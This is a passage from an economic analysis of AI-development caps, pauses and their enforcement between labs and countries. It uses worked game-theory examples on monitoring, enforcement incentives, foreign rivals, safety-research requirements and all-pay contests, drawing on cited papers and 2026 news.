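| Its own secret advance succeeds | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own program, and it will want to because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if its rival discovers the breach in time and 3.2 if not. Complying is worth 2.5, which is at least as good as cheating on average if the chance of timely discovery is 32 percent or more.

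How much monitoring that takes depends on how long the rival has to react. If inspectors would uncover a breach at an average rate of m per month, and the rival must act within w months, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Writing C for the payoff when both pause, R for the race and T for a successful secret advance, the monitoring must satisfy

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, so the leader has 12 months to react and m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach. Monitoring can be this weak because the countries gain so much from the pause that even a one-in-three chance of losing it deters a breach.

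Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to racing. Without monitoring, pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the time to respond is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

### Why the time to respond runs out

During the pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan again assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret program launched in month 24 therefore starts with four times the research capacity of one launched on the first day. Its catch-up time only halves, because most of the follower's early progress comes from absorbing what the leader already knows, and in the model extra chips do not speed that up.

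| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The time to respond drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, adequate monitoring would still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth, so both countries would rather race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms likewise found it harder to keep pacing when they learned of each other's progress late. Here the pause becomes harder to sustain over time even if inspectors become no slower.

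If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last through month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a cheating country to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all, because the countries would need 13.8 months to respond and have only 12. If restarting took two months, the agreement could last only 10.9 months instead of 18.9. Adding a verified commitment that the follower does as much safety research as the leader would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, since a safer pause is worth more to both.

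A pause is hardest to arrange between closely matched rivals. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. No pause between them could start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China. On Gan's numbers, such a pause would need much cheaper monitoring, controls on the growth of computing power, or some other safeguard.

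The value of cheaper monitoring is clearer than any of the dates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into locating computing power, checking that known computing power is not running a large training job, and confirming that tests of models are authentic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable when the first defector gains less, and that good verification helps by making a large lead hard to build.

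Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also calls the other national values illustrative. He fixes the leader's own opportunity to cheat at 12 months throughout. If growing computing power shortened that opportunity too, the limit could fall to 12.4 months. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm. Gan treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having won strategic control, although in his simulation the leader would still finish the takeoff first after restarting on schedule. If a temporary lead is worth little, the agreement should last longer than the example implies.

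The chosen risks matter even more. Gan's simulation of the same race gives a catastrophe risk of 80 percent if both countries race and 2.3 percent if both complete the pause. With those figures, a country that discovered a breach in the first six months would rather wait than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. The agreement would be sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research had made a race more survivable. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. The 18.9-month result therefore depends on a risk high enough to make the pause worthwhile but low enough that a country would resume racing after a breach.

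Deterrence is also a weaker goal than prevention. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause.

### Enforcement is also a choice

In Gan's model, countries decide how much monitoring to buy. In the calculations with fines, the fine and the chance of detection were taken as given. In practice somebody chooses both, and may change them after seeing what developers do.

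An inspector's own incentives are one reason enforcement may not hold. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) models drug companies and a regulator that inspects only if enough firms cheat to justify the cost of inspections. When every firm complies, inspecting is a waste of money, but if the regulator stops, cheating becomes profitable again.

Suppose a developer's rival obeys the cap of one third. An inspection costs the authority 0.1, always exposes a breach, and is worth 0.5 to the authority when it finds one. The authority will therefore inspect only if it thinks a breach is at least 20 percent likely. With a fine of 1.85, the developer will comply only if the chance of inspection is at least 25 percent. In equilibrium, the developer cheats 20 percent of the time and the authority inspects 25 percent of the time. Doubling the fine cuts inspections to 12.5 percent but leaves cheating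 at 20 percent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that researchers call this the paradox of penalties and have debated whether it holds when the game is repeated or has more players.

The paradox disappears if the authority can commit to inspecting a quarter of the time, regardless of what it expects to find. One way to commit is to require an outside audit every year by law, as RAISE Act 2.0 would. Another is to pay a separate body to do the monitoring, although that body might collude with the companies it inspects. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* suggests choosing the legal standard with the enforcers' motivation in mind, and finds that under such standards the largest possible fines can do more harm than good.

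An authority may also catch a developer cheating and decline to punish it. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026, weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as a preliminary step before compliance proceedings, so they provide little evidence of whether the Commission will fine a leading American lab. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". If developers expect such threats to deter fines, the effective φ is lower than the law implies, even with perfect detection.

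Politics can lower the penalty before anyone breaks the rule. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that the New York legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. New York Law Journal (2025) says the governor pressed for much lower penalties, and describes the final amounts as modest. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives endorsed a federal approach in late September 2026 that favors self-regulation over government oversight.

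The developers in the worked example prefer the cap to a race, so they would have no reason to resist strong enforcement that applied to both of them. If real developers lobby for weak enforcement, they may think the danger is smaller than the example assumes, expect to win the race, or doubt that the rule would restrain their rivals, and the lobbying alone does not show which of these is true.

When enforcement responds to the race, an authority's present strength is a poor guide to how fast developers will run later. Three authorities could each impose an expected penalty of 1 on two developers running at 0.5, yet respond differently when the reward for being ahead doubles. If the first keeps the penalty at 1, the developers speed up to 0.75. If the second sets the penalty at 2x, where x is the developers' average speed, they speed up only to 0.67. The third might ease off as they speed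 up, perhaps for fear of losing the industry to another country. If it sets the penalty at 2 − 2x, the penalty falls to zero and both developers run at full speed. These results assume that each developer ignores its own effect on the penalty.

The incidents that prompt a law can also make its effect harder to measure. The sponsors of RAISE Act 2.0 cited recent incidents involving AI systems as evidence that stronger oversight was needed. The same incidents might frighten developers into slowing down on their own. Comparing speeds before and after the law took effect would then credit the law with this voluntary slowdown as well as its own effect. Comparing the voluntary equilibrium with the capped one avoids this error only by assuming that enforcement and voluntary caution have no common cause.

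## Rivals and activities that the cap does not cover

Even an authority that catches every breach controls only the developers in its jurisdiction and the activities its rule names. Developers can keep racing in any activity the rule leaves out.

### Two developers inside the rule and one outside

Suppose a third developer joins the worked example. The reward for being ahead now depends on a developer's lead over the average speed of its two rivals, and the shared harm is half the square of the three speeds added together. Speeding up pays until

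3 = 2x_i + (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)

so three free developers each run at 0.6. Each goes slower than it would with a single rival, because the third developer makes the race more dangerous, but their total speed is 1.8 instead of 1.5.

If two of the three developers work in a country that caps speed at one third and the other works abroad, the foreign developer speeds up from 0.6 to 0.78. The table compares this case with rules that cover fewer or more developers.

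| Developers capped at 1/3 | Total speed | Payoff of each capped developer | Payoff of each free developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | – | −0.78 |
| One | 1.67 | −1.17 | −0.33 |
| Two | 1.44 | −0.71 | 0.35 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.06 | – |

The national rule achieves 44 percent of the cut in total speed that a rule for all three developers would. It covers two of the three, and the foreign developer speeds up enough to undo a third of their slowdown.

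Under the rule, the two capped developers stay level with each other, so restraint puts neither at a disadvantage to the other. Both are still 0.44 slower than the foreign developer. Because a developer's lead is measured against the average of its two rivals, each capped developer loses 0.22, compared with 0.33 for one that holds back alone. Both end up slightly better off than in a free race, though the foreign developer gains far more. The drop in danger is worth a little more to the capped developers than the benefit and position they give up.

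A developer outside the rule also changes which cap is best. If the rule covers all three developers, they do best with a cap of 0.18. If it covers only two, those two do best with a cap of 0.40, and any cap below 0.19 leaves them worse off than no rule. The best cap for a worldwide rule would therefore hurt the developers it covers if it were adopted as a national rule.

The foreign developer has no reason to join, because it gets 0.35 outside the rule and would get 0.06 inside it. It would accept a common rule if the alternative were a free race, so the country with the cap could threaten to lift it. But that country's own developers would each lose 0.07 if it carried out the threat, and the foreign developer may not believe the threat.

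### A foreign rival that learns from the leader

The outsider in this example speeds up because the others have made the race safer. A follower that copies the leader may slow down instead, because it soon has less to copy. Gan builds this into his model of two countries. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds capability at a rate a, and each month it also closes a fraction δ of the capability gap by learning what the leader already knows. If the leader stops, the follower runs out of things to learn and has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. In the simplest version, where a is constant, it catches up after

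T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap when the leader stops. If the follower at first gets four times as much progress from the leader as from its own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. In the full model, where computing power keeps growing, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

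Gan takes the size of the lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, then calculates that 81 percent of progress would have to be borrowed for the two to be consistent. If that share were 41 percent, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and with no borrowing it would need only six.

In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese AI companies have far less computing power than their American competitors and have turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions to keep pace. The shortage of computing power supports Gan's assumption that the follower's own research is slow. The companies' own solutions are evidence against it, because a company that can find these doesn't have to wait for the leader to do so first.

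A leader can slow down and keep its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could by its own research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed when the two have equally capable models. Research has diminishing returns to computing power, so the leader can match that pace with about 0.85 percent of its computing power, compared with the 50 percent it uses in a race. But the limit of 0.06 percent that was best for three labs without a foreign rival is too strict, because the follower would overtake the leader after about 14 months.

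### How a domestic limit can raise global risk

A government with a foreign rival has to consider the danger from both countries' systems. The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races at full speed. The results depend heavily on what happens when one country completes the takeoff period. In the middle column, the danger then ends everywhere, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to neutralize the other program. In the last column, both programs run to completion.

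| Rule for the leading country | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger (percent) | Risk if both programs run to completion (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 99 |
| 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29 | 94 |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41 | 86 |
| 2.5% for capability research, 5% for safety | 57 | 83 |
| 0.85% for capability research, 5% for safety | 72 | 72 |
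| 50% for capability research, 25% for safety | 57 | 99 |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97 | 99 |
| Research only with models from some months earlier | 87 | 97 |

If the first arrival ends the danger, the last two rules, the ceiling and the lag, are worse than no rule when there is a foreign rival. The ceiling slows research just enough to keep the monthly danger below a set level. The lag resembles the proposed 60-to-90-day wait between generations of models. Without a foreign rival, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag lowers it to 68 percent. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when its systems are most dangerous. The rival then draws close, and two countries have highly dangerous systems instead of one.

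A pause at the start has a different effect. The leader stops while its systems are still relatively safe, builds up safety knowledge and chips for a year, and then finishes ahead of its rival. If the idle chips serve customers during that year instead of doing safety research, the risk is 71 percent rather than 29 percent, and the follower takes the lead.

Amodei argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. In Gan's model, a national pause can provide only one of those years, because the follower catches up after 12 months. Even a one-year pause uses up the whole lead, which leaves no margin if the follower is faster than expected.

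These comparisons change if both programs run to completion. A free race then carries a 99 percent risk, so no domestic rule can make it much worse, and the 12-month pause lowers it only to 94 percent. The slowest rule in the table becomes the best one, because a slow leader gives the follower less to copy and more time to learn how to make its own systems safe. So whether a national cap should preserve a lead for a final sprint depends on whether winning the race would end the danger from the loser. Gan assumes an answer in each column and does not derive one.

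### Does a national cap hand over the lead?

The most common objection to a national cap is that it gives the lead to a foreign rival. When President Trump was asked that same month whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also expected winning to help address the technology's risks. The middle column of Gan's table is based on roughly that assumption, but a race still carries a risk of 80 percent in that column, and 67 of the 80 points come from the leader's own systems.

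The objection is much stronger if the danger is small, so much of the argument about China is about how dangerous the race is. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump called the warnings from AI companies a hoax, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed the risks as overblown. If the shared harm in the three-developer example were a tenth as large at every speed, developers without a cap would all run at full speed and get 0.55 each. A national cap of one third would leave the two covered developers with only 0.08 each. With the original harm, the same cap leaves them slightly better off than no cap.

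People who favor pacing accept part of the objection. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that the size of the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. His plan has three steps, though he does not insist on their order: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination.

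One reply to the objection is that a lead lasts longer than it appears to, and that policy can extend it. In Gan's model, if the follower learns from the leader at half the rate, for example because the labs have better security, the leader can pause for up to 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. The risk after a pause of maximum length then falls from 29 to 18 percent. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for restrictions on chip sales, extends the maximum pause to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent. Gan does not consider what such measures would cost or whether they would work.

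They might also make it harder to bring the rival under a common rule. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the state-run China Daily, which called the American companies' proposal an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance" and criticized efforts to block China's access to chips. China Daily also said the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. Its main objection is to exclusion, though a newspaper editorial is weak evidence of what a government would sign.

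The other response is for both countries to pause. If they pause for 12 months, the risk is 27 percent, barely below the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. But a matched pause can last longer, because neither country loses ground to the other. The risk falls to 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. These figures assume that both countries comply, which requires the monitoring discussed in the previous section, and that the danger ends when the first program is completed. If the second program also runs to completion, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is still 79 percent.

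A slower takeoff strengthens the case for a mutual pause. When Gan doubles the full-speed takeoff period from 18 to 36 months, the risk that remains after the leader's best solo pause rises from 29 to 49 percent. A 36-month mutual pause leaves a risk of about 10 percent.

### When developers can race by another route

A rule that covers every developer can still leave out some of the ways they compete. A limit on large training runs, for instance, does not stop a lab from improving its algorithms or combining many smaller models.

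In this version of the example with two developers and a cap of one third, the cap applies only to large training runs. Each developer can go faster by another route, which adds just as much benefit, lead and danger but lowers the developer's payoff by an extra 1 for each unit of speed. The net gain from speeding up falls from 3 to 2, and both developers run at 0.5. They chose the same speed under a complete cap with an expected penalty of 1 per unit, and the enforcement level is again 0.5.

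An incomplete cap thus works like a tax equal to the extra cost of getting around it. It holds developers to a speed of one third only if the other route costs at least 1.67 more per unit. If the other route costs no more than the one the rule covers, both developers race at 0.75 and the cap has no effect, even if they comply fully. The extra cost is also pure waste in this example. At a speed of 0.5, the developers get 0.08 each, compared with 0.25 if a complete cap had held them to that speed.

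This is a reason to define a cap by what makes a developer dangerous or puts it ahead, where an authority can measure that. A narrow definition is easier to enforce but gives developers more ways around it. They may also find easier ways around it, so the rule would gradually lose its effect.

### Requiring more safety research

A requirement to do safety research does not cap how fast labs work. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a required safety share of 25 percent led the labs to raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, so the risk fell only from 75 to 54 percent. A 10 percent requirement led to a capability share of 59 percent and a risk of 67.5 percent.

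The labs speed up because safety research makes delay less valuable to them. When labs know more about safety, less danger remains, so an extra month of delay removes less of it but sets them back in the race as much as before.

By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had stayed at 50 percent capability research. Their reaction cancels about a quarter of that reduction. He finds a similar rebound when safety research becomes more productive and no rule is in place. If each month of safety research yields a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed, but labs raise capability research to 61 percent and the risk falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements he tries, the labs' reaction cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction.

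The same reasoning applies to audits that increase safety work without limiting speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026. The rebound may also be smaller in practice. Gan's labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose nothing by taking away all of their customers' computing power. A company that pays for its chips with customer revenue would have more reason not to do so.

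Unlike a speed limit, a safety requirement does not slow the leader, which is an advantage when a foreign rival is outside the rule. In the table of national rules, a 25 percent safety share with capability research held at 50 percent leaves a risk of 57 percent if the first arrival ends the danger. That risk is as low as under the best limit on capability research alone, and the leader keeps as much of its lead as in a free race. But racing labs would not keep capability research at 50 percent unless something held them there. If both programs run to completion, the requirement achieves almost nothing, because it leaves the follower's systems as dangerous as before.

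### Waiting before release

A rule can also restrict the release of a system without restricting its development. Qi studies a mandatory waiting period in the model of two firms that compete to release first. A firm must announce that its system is ready and then wait before selling it. The central assumption is that development stops at the announcement, much as a drug company cannot reformulate a drug while regulators review it.

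Qi concludes that such a rule backfires. Firms keep the release date they would have chosen without it and announce earlier to fit in the waiting period. In the numerical example, unregulated firms release at time 0.38 with a quality of 0.32. With a waiting period of 0.19, they would announce at 0.19, freeze their systems at a quality of 0.17, and release those worse systems at 0.38, leaving society worse off than with no rule.

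The payoffs in the model do not lead to this result, however. Both firms face the same wait, so it delays the rewards for going first and going second equally and doesn't change which is better. By Qi's formula, a firm would earn about 0.12 by announcing first at 0.19, but about 0.21 by letting its rival go first and announcing a much better system later, so neither firm would announce that early. Both would still announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, so the wait would delay the products without changing their quality.

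Quality would fall if something else fixed the release date, such as a contract to deliver by a certain day, because each day of waiting would then leave one day less for development. A fixed date is possible, but it is an additional assumption, and Qi's calculation is weak evidence that waiting periods in general do harm.

Whether a waiting period helps depends on what firms may do during it. Qi notes that the rule raises quality if firms can keep improving their systems while they wait. In the example, a wait of 0.19 would raise quality from 0.32 to 0.43. A regulator could get some of this benefit by letting firms fix problems during a review and then retesting the system, though each retest would take time. Qi's closest real case is China, where since August 2023 developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI services. Qi leaves open whether that process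 has lowered the quality of Chinese systems.

### Rules for one company in a chain

A rule may also cover the wrong company. One firm may build a general-purpose model that a specialist then adapts for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can lower safety. Regulating only the specialist can seem natural because some uses are much riskier than others.

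The table extends their equal-split example to more requirements. Revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Requirement | Safety added by the builder | Safety of the finished product | Builder's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
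| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the builder | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 from the builder, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the builder invests because the specialist adds the same 0.25 however much the builder invests. If the builder added nothing, the finished product would reach only 0.25, and the builder would earn 0.125 instead of 0.19. Requiring the finished product to reach 0.4 removes this reason to invest, because the specialist must then make up for whatever the builder leaves out.

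A requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, because the builder earns more by making its usual investment. From 0.375 to 0.5, the builder stops investing, and the finished product is less safe than it would be without a rule. Above 0.5, safety improves, but the builder takes all of the specialist's profit and invests just enough to keep the specialist in the market.

A requirement on the builder alone also improves safety but leaves the builder worse off, while a requirement on each firm benefits both. The firms could have agreed to these investments without a law, but the specialist invests after the builder and would then gain by investing less than it had promised. The builder would expect this and invest less in the first place. The law makes both promises reliable, as a common cap does for rivals.

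A weak requirement is also less likely to backfire if enforcement against specialists is lax, because the builder then cannot count on them to comply and make up for its own neglect.

Laufer and colleagues also simulate a builder that supplies a general-purpose model to three specialists, where each firm chooses both safety and performance. A safety requirement of 1.2 on the specialists alone made the products less safe in two of the three uses and lowered total safety across all three. When they added a requirement of 0.8 on the general-purpose model, regulation no longer made the products less safe.

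## Caps when one rival is stronger

Real developers differ in chips, staff and customers, so a cap that binds one may be slack for another. In the example with two developers, suppose each unit of speed brings an own benefit of 2.5 to the stronger developer and 1.5 to the weaker one. Each still gains 1 for every unit by which it leads. Own benefit and the reward for being ahead then sum to 3.5 for the stronger developer and 2.5 for the weaker one. Speeding up pays until

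3.5 = 3x_1 + x_2 for the stronger developer, and

2.5 = 3x_2 + x_1 for the weaker one.

| Cap | Speed of the stronger | Speed of the weaker | Payoff of the stronger | Payoff of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.66 | −0.64 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.39 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A cap of 0.8 binds only the stronger developer. The weaker one speeds up from 0.50 to 0.57, which offsets a third of its rival's slowdown. A cap binds both developers only if it is set below 0.625.

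When one rival is stronger, a cap can make the weaker developer go faster than it would with no rule. Its voluntary restraint is 0.5, but under a cap of 0.6 it shows only 0.4, the minimum the cap allows. Any cap between 0.5 and 1 has this effect, although total speed still falls. Equal rivals under a common cap, by contrast, each show their voluntary restraint or the enforced level, whichever is larger.

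A cap shifts position from the stronger developer to the weaker one. The lead in speed shrinks from 0.5 to 0.23 under a cap of 0.8 and disappears at 0.625. No cap makes up for this loss, since even the stronger developer's best cap, 0.42, gives it 0.52, compared with 0.88 in a free race.

A leader with a smaller advantage may want a cap. If the sums are 3.2 and 2.8, the leader gets 0.22 in a free race and 0.40 under a cap of 0.37. It stops gaining from any cap once the sums are about 3.3 and 2.7. So a leader that calls for a cap purely out of self-interest probably either has a small advantage or expects the cap not to reduce its advantage.

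### When a cap makes rivals try harder

A cap can raise total effort if the slightest lead decides the winner. Economists model such races as all-pay contests, in which every contestant spends its effort whether or not it wins, and the one with the highest effort takes the whole prize. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, analyzed two lobbyists competing for a political favor, and suggest that limits on research spending could likewise increase total spending and make an innovation arrive sooner.

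Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the stronger contestant and 4 to the weaker one. If either chose a predictable level of effort, its rival would go slightly higher or give up, so both randomize. The stronger one picks any level from 0 to 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The weaker one makes no effort 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way, for an overall average of 0.8.

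| Cap on effort | Average effort of the stronger | Average effort of the weaker | Total effort | Stronger's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

Without a cap, the weaker contestant often holds back because its rival can always outbid it. Under a cap just below 2, the rival can only tie a contestant who goes to the cap, and a coin toss then decides the winner. An even chance at the prize is worth 2 to the weaker contestant, slightly more than the cap, so both contestants go to the cap every time. The stronger contestant's average effort barely changes, the weaker one's more than doubles, and total effort reaches nearly 4. Total effort falls below 2.8 only if the cap is under 1.4.

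A cap of 3 leaves average effort unchanged. The contestants lower their highest efforts to the cap, but they also raise some lower efforts to it, and the two changes cancel out.

A cap can also draw in new rivals. A third contestant that values the prize at 3.6 would stay out of the uncapped contest. Under a cap of 1.1, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 1.2 to it, so it can profitably join, which raises total effort from 2.2 to 3.3.

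### Caps that rivals can exceed at a cost

Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, objected that contestants can usually exceed a cap at some cost, whether by paying a fine or by competing in another way. The University of Oregon, for example, obeyed strict limits on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room.

If the extra cost is the same for both contestants, the stronger one can still outbid the weaker, so the weaker still holds back. Each in effect chooses how much to spend in total, including fines, and the cap doesn't affect that choice. Total cost stays at 2.8, and the stronger contestant still wins 80 percent of the time. But part of the spending now goes to fines or less effective methods, so effort falls.

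An unbreakable cap can lead to nearly twice as much total effort as a cap with a steep penalty for exceeding it. With a cap of 1.9 and a penalty so steep that nobody goes much beyond it, Kaplan and Wettstein's formulas give a total effort of about 2.0. If nobody can exceed the cap, total effort is 3.8. Under the steep penalty, the stronger contestant can still get ahead by slightly exceeding the cap, which is enough to discourage its rival. A fixed fine has the same effect as an unbreakable cap if the expected fine is at least 5, which is what the stronger contestant would gain by turning a tie into a certain win.

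Che and Gale (2006), in a reply under the same title, showed that even a breakable cap can intensify competition when contestants have different costs. Suppose both value the prize at 4, but effort costs the stronger contestant half as much. Their formulas give these results for three rules that make effort above 2 more expensive:

| Rule for effort above 2 | Total effort | Total cost | Weaker's chance of winning |
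|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.00 | 25% |
| A fine that doubles the money needed for each extra unit | 2.63 | 2.00 | 25% |
| A non-monetary penalty of 1 per unit for either contestant | 2.94 | 2.50 | 34% |
| A limit on an input that only the stronger relies on, costing it 0.25 more per unit | 3.38 | 2.50 | 34% |

The fine preserves the stronger contestant's advantage, because that contestant can also raise the money for the fine at half the cost. A non-monetary penalty, such as prison, hurts both contestants equally and so narrows the advantage. Che and Gale prove that total cost, including the penalties, then rises. But effort, which would make a research race dangerous, falls slightly in this example.

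The limit on one input does raise effort. It shrinks the stronger contestant's advantage, so the weaker one tries harder. The stronger one cannot relax in response, because its rival's costs haven't changed. A ceiling on training compute could have this effect if the leading lab relies on huge training runs and its rival on better algorithms.

Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, studied contests with many contestants and prizes. An unbreakable cap always lowers total effort if each unit of effort costs the same, but can raise it if costs climb steeply at high effort. In one of their examples, effort above 0.25 costs four times as much per unit, and half the contestants can win. A cap of 0.25 raises average effort from 0.156 to 0.167 and leaves no contestant worse off. Caps that contestants can exceed at a cost always lower effort in these large contests, even when costs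 differ.

The effect of changing a cap depends on the number of contestants. In a large contest, everyone faces nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap has only a small effect. With two unequal contestants, the weaker one faces tougher competition, and a slightly lower cap can suddenly end its reluctance. Few companies compete at the frontier of AI, so the results for two contestants are probably more relevant.

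### How closely a research race fits

A research race resembles an all-pay contest in that a lab cannot recover what it spent on a model that came second. The biggest difference is that extra effort in a dangerous race also threatens everyone else. In Che and Gale's model, effort costs only the contestant that makes it, so extra effort at worst wastes money.

Adding this harm to the model reduces the contestants' effort, but a cap can still increase it. If every unit of effort by either contestant lowers both contestants' payoffs by 0.5, each loses 1.5 instead of 1 per unit of its own effort. Total effort without a cap falls from 2.8 to 1.9. A cap just under 1.33 would raise it to nearly 2.7, making the race more dangerous.

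The effect depends more on whether a tiny lead is decisive. In the worked example, the reward grows in proportion to the lead, so the weaker developer never gives up just because it cannot win. Capping its rival therefore does not remove any discouragement, and the weaker developer speeds up by only a third as much as its rival slows down. Gan's three AI labs also compete less sharply than all-pay contestants, since a head start improves a lab's odds but does not guarantee a win. AI companies also earn money from products that are not the best on the market. Che and Gale's result applies better to a race for a single patent, or for a decisive military advantage, under a limit that nobody can break.

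Effort may also change what winning is worth, for instance if a rushed system is less valuable. Betto and Thomas (2021), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, found that a contestant with higher costs and a less valuable prize can then earn more than its rival. An authority that looked only at developers' resources could therefore misjudge which one a cap would help.

### Do caps protect the leading firms?

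Che and Gale's cap helps the weaker side, but critics of AI regulation expect it to help the stronger one. The American Conservative predicts that regulation would impose burdens only well-funded, established companies could meet. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies' requests for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

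Whether a cap protects a leader depends partly on what kind of lead it has. The worked example counts only the difference in current speed, which a tight cap removes. But a real lab also leads through the capability it has already built up. If the stronger developer in the example is already ahead, its lead grows by 0.5 per round in a free race and by 0.23 under a cap of 0.8. Under a cap of 0.625 or less, the lead stays the same size. Amodei's assurance that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage is consistent with a constant lead.

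The critics have a stronger case if the faster developer is a newcomer. Suppose that in a free race the newcomer runs at 1.0 and the incumbent at 0.5. The newcomer then catches up by 0.5 per round without a cap, by 0.23 under a cap of 0.8, and not at all under a cap of 0.625. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) raises a similar concern about Meta. It puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones and says the gap will close unless Washington keeps it open. If Meta is not gaining on the leaders, a common cap would not be what keeps it behind.

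When Roussel and colleagues let one state be more capable than the other, they found cases in which the frontrunner pauses voluntarily while the laggard races. The frontrunner is already likely to win and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. In these cases, a pause imposed on both states would restrain only the laggard, making the race safer and protecting the frontrunner's lead.

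### Limits that let a follower catch up

A cap can shrink an existing lead if the follower learns from the leader. In the simple version of Gan's model of two countries, the follower advances by its own research, a, plus a fraction δ of the gap. If the leader keeps a constant speed u, the gap settles at

(u − a)/δ

Suppose the leader runs at full speed and the follower keeps pace, getting four fifths of its progress by learning from the leader. A common cap at half the leader's full speed would not limit the follower's own research, which runs at only a fifth of that speed. The follower would then gain on the leader until the gap had shrunk by more than 60 percent.

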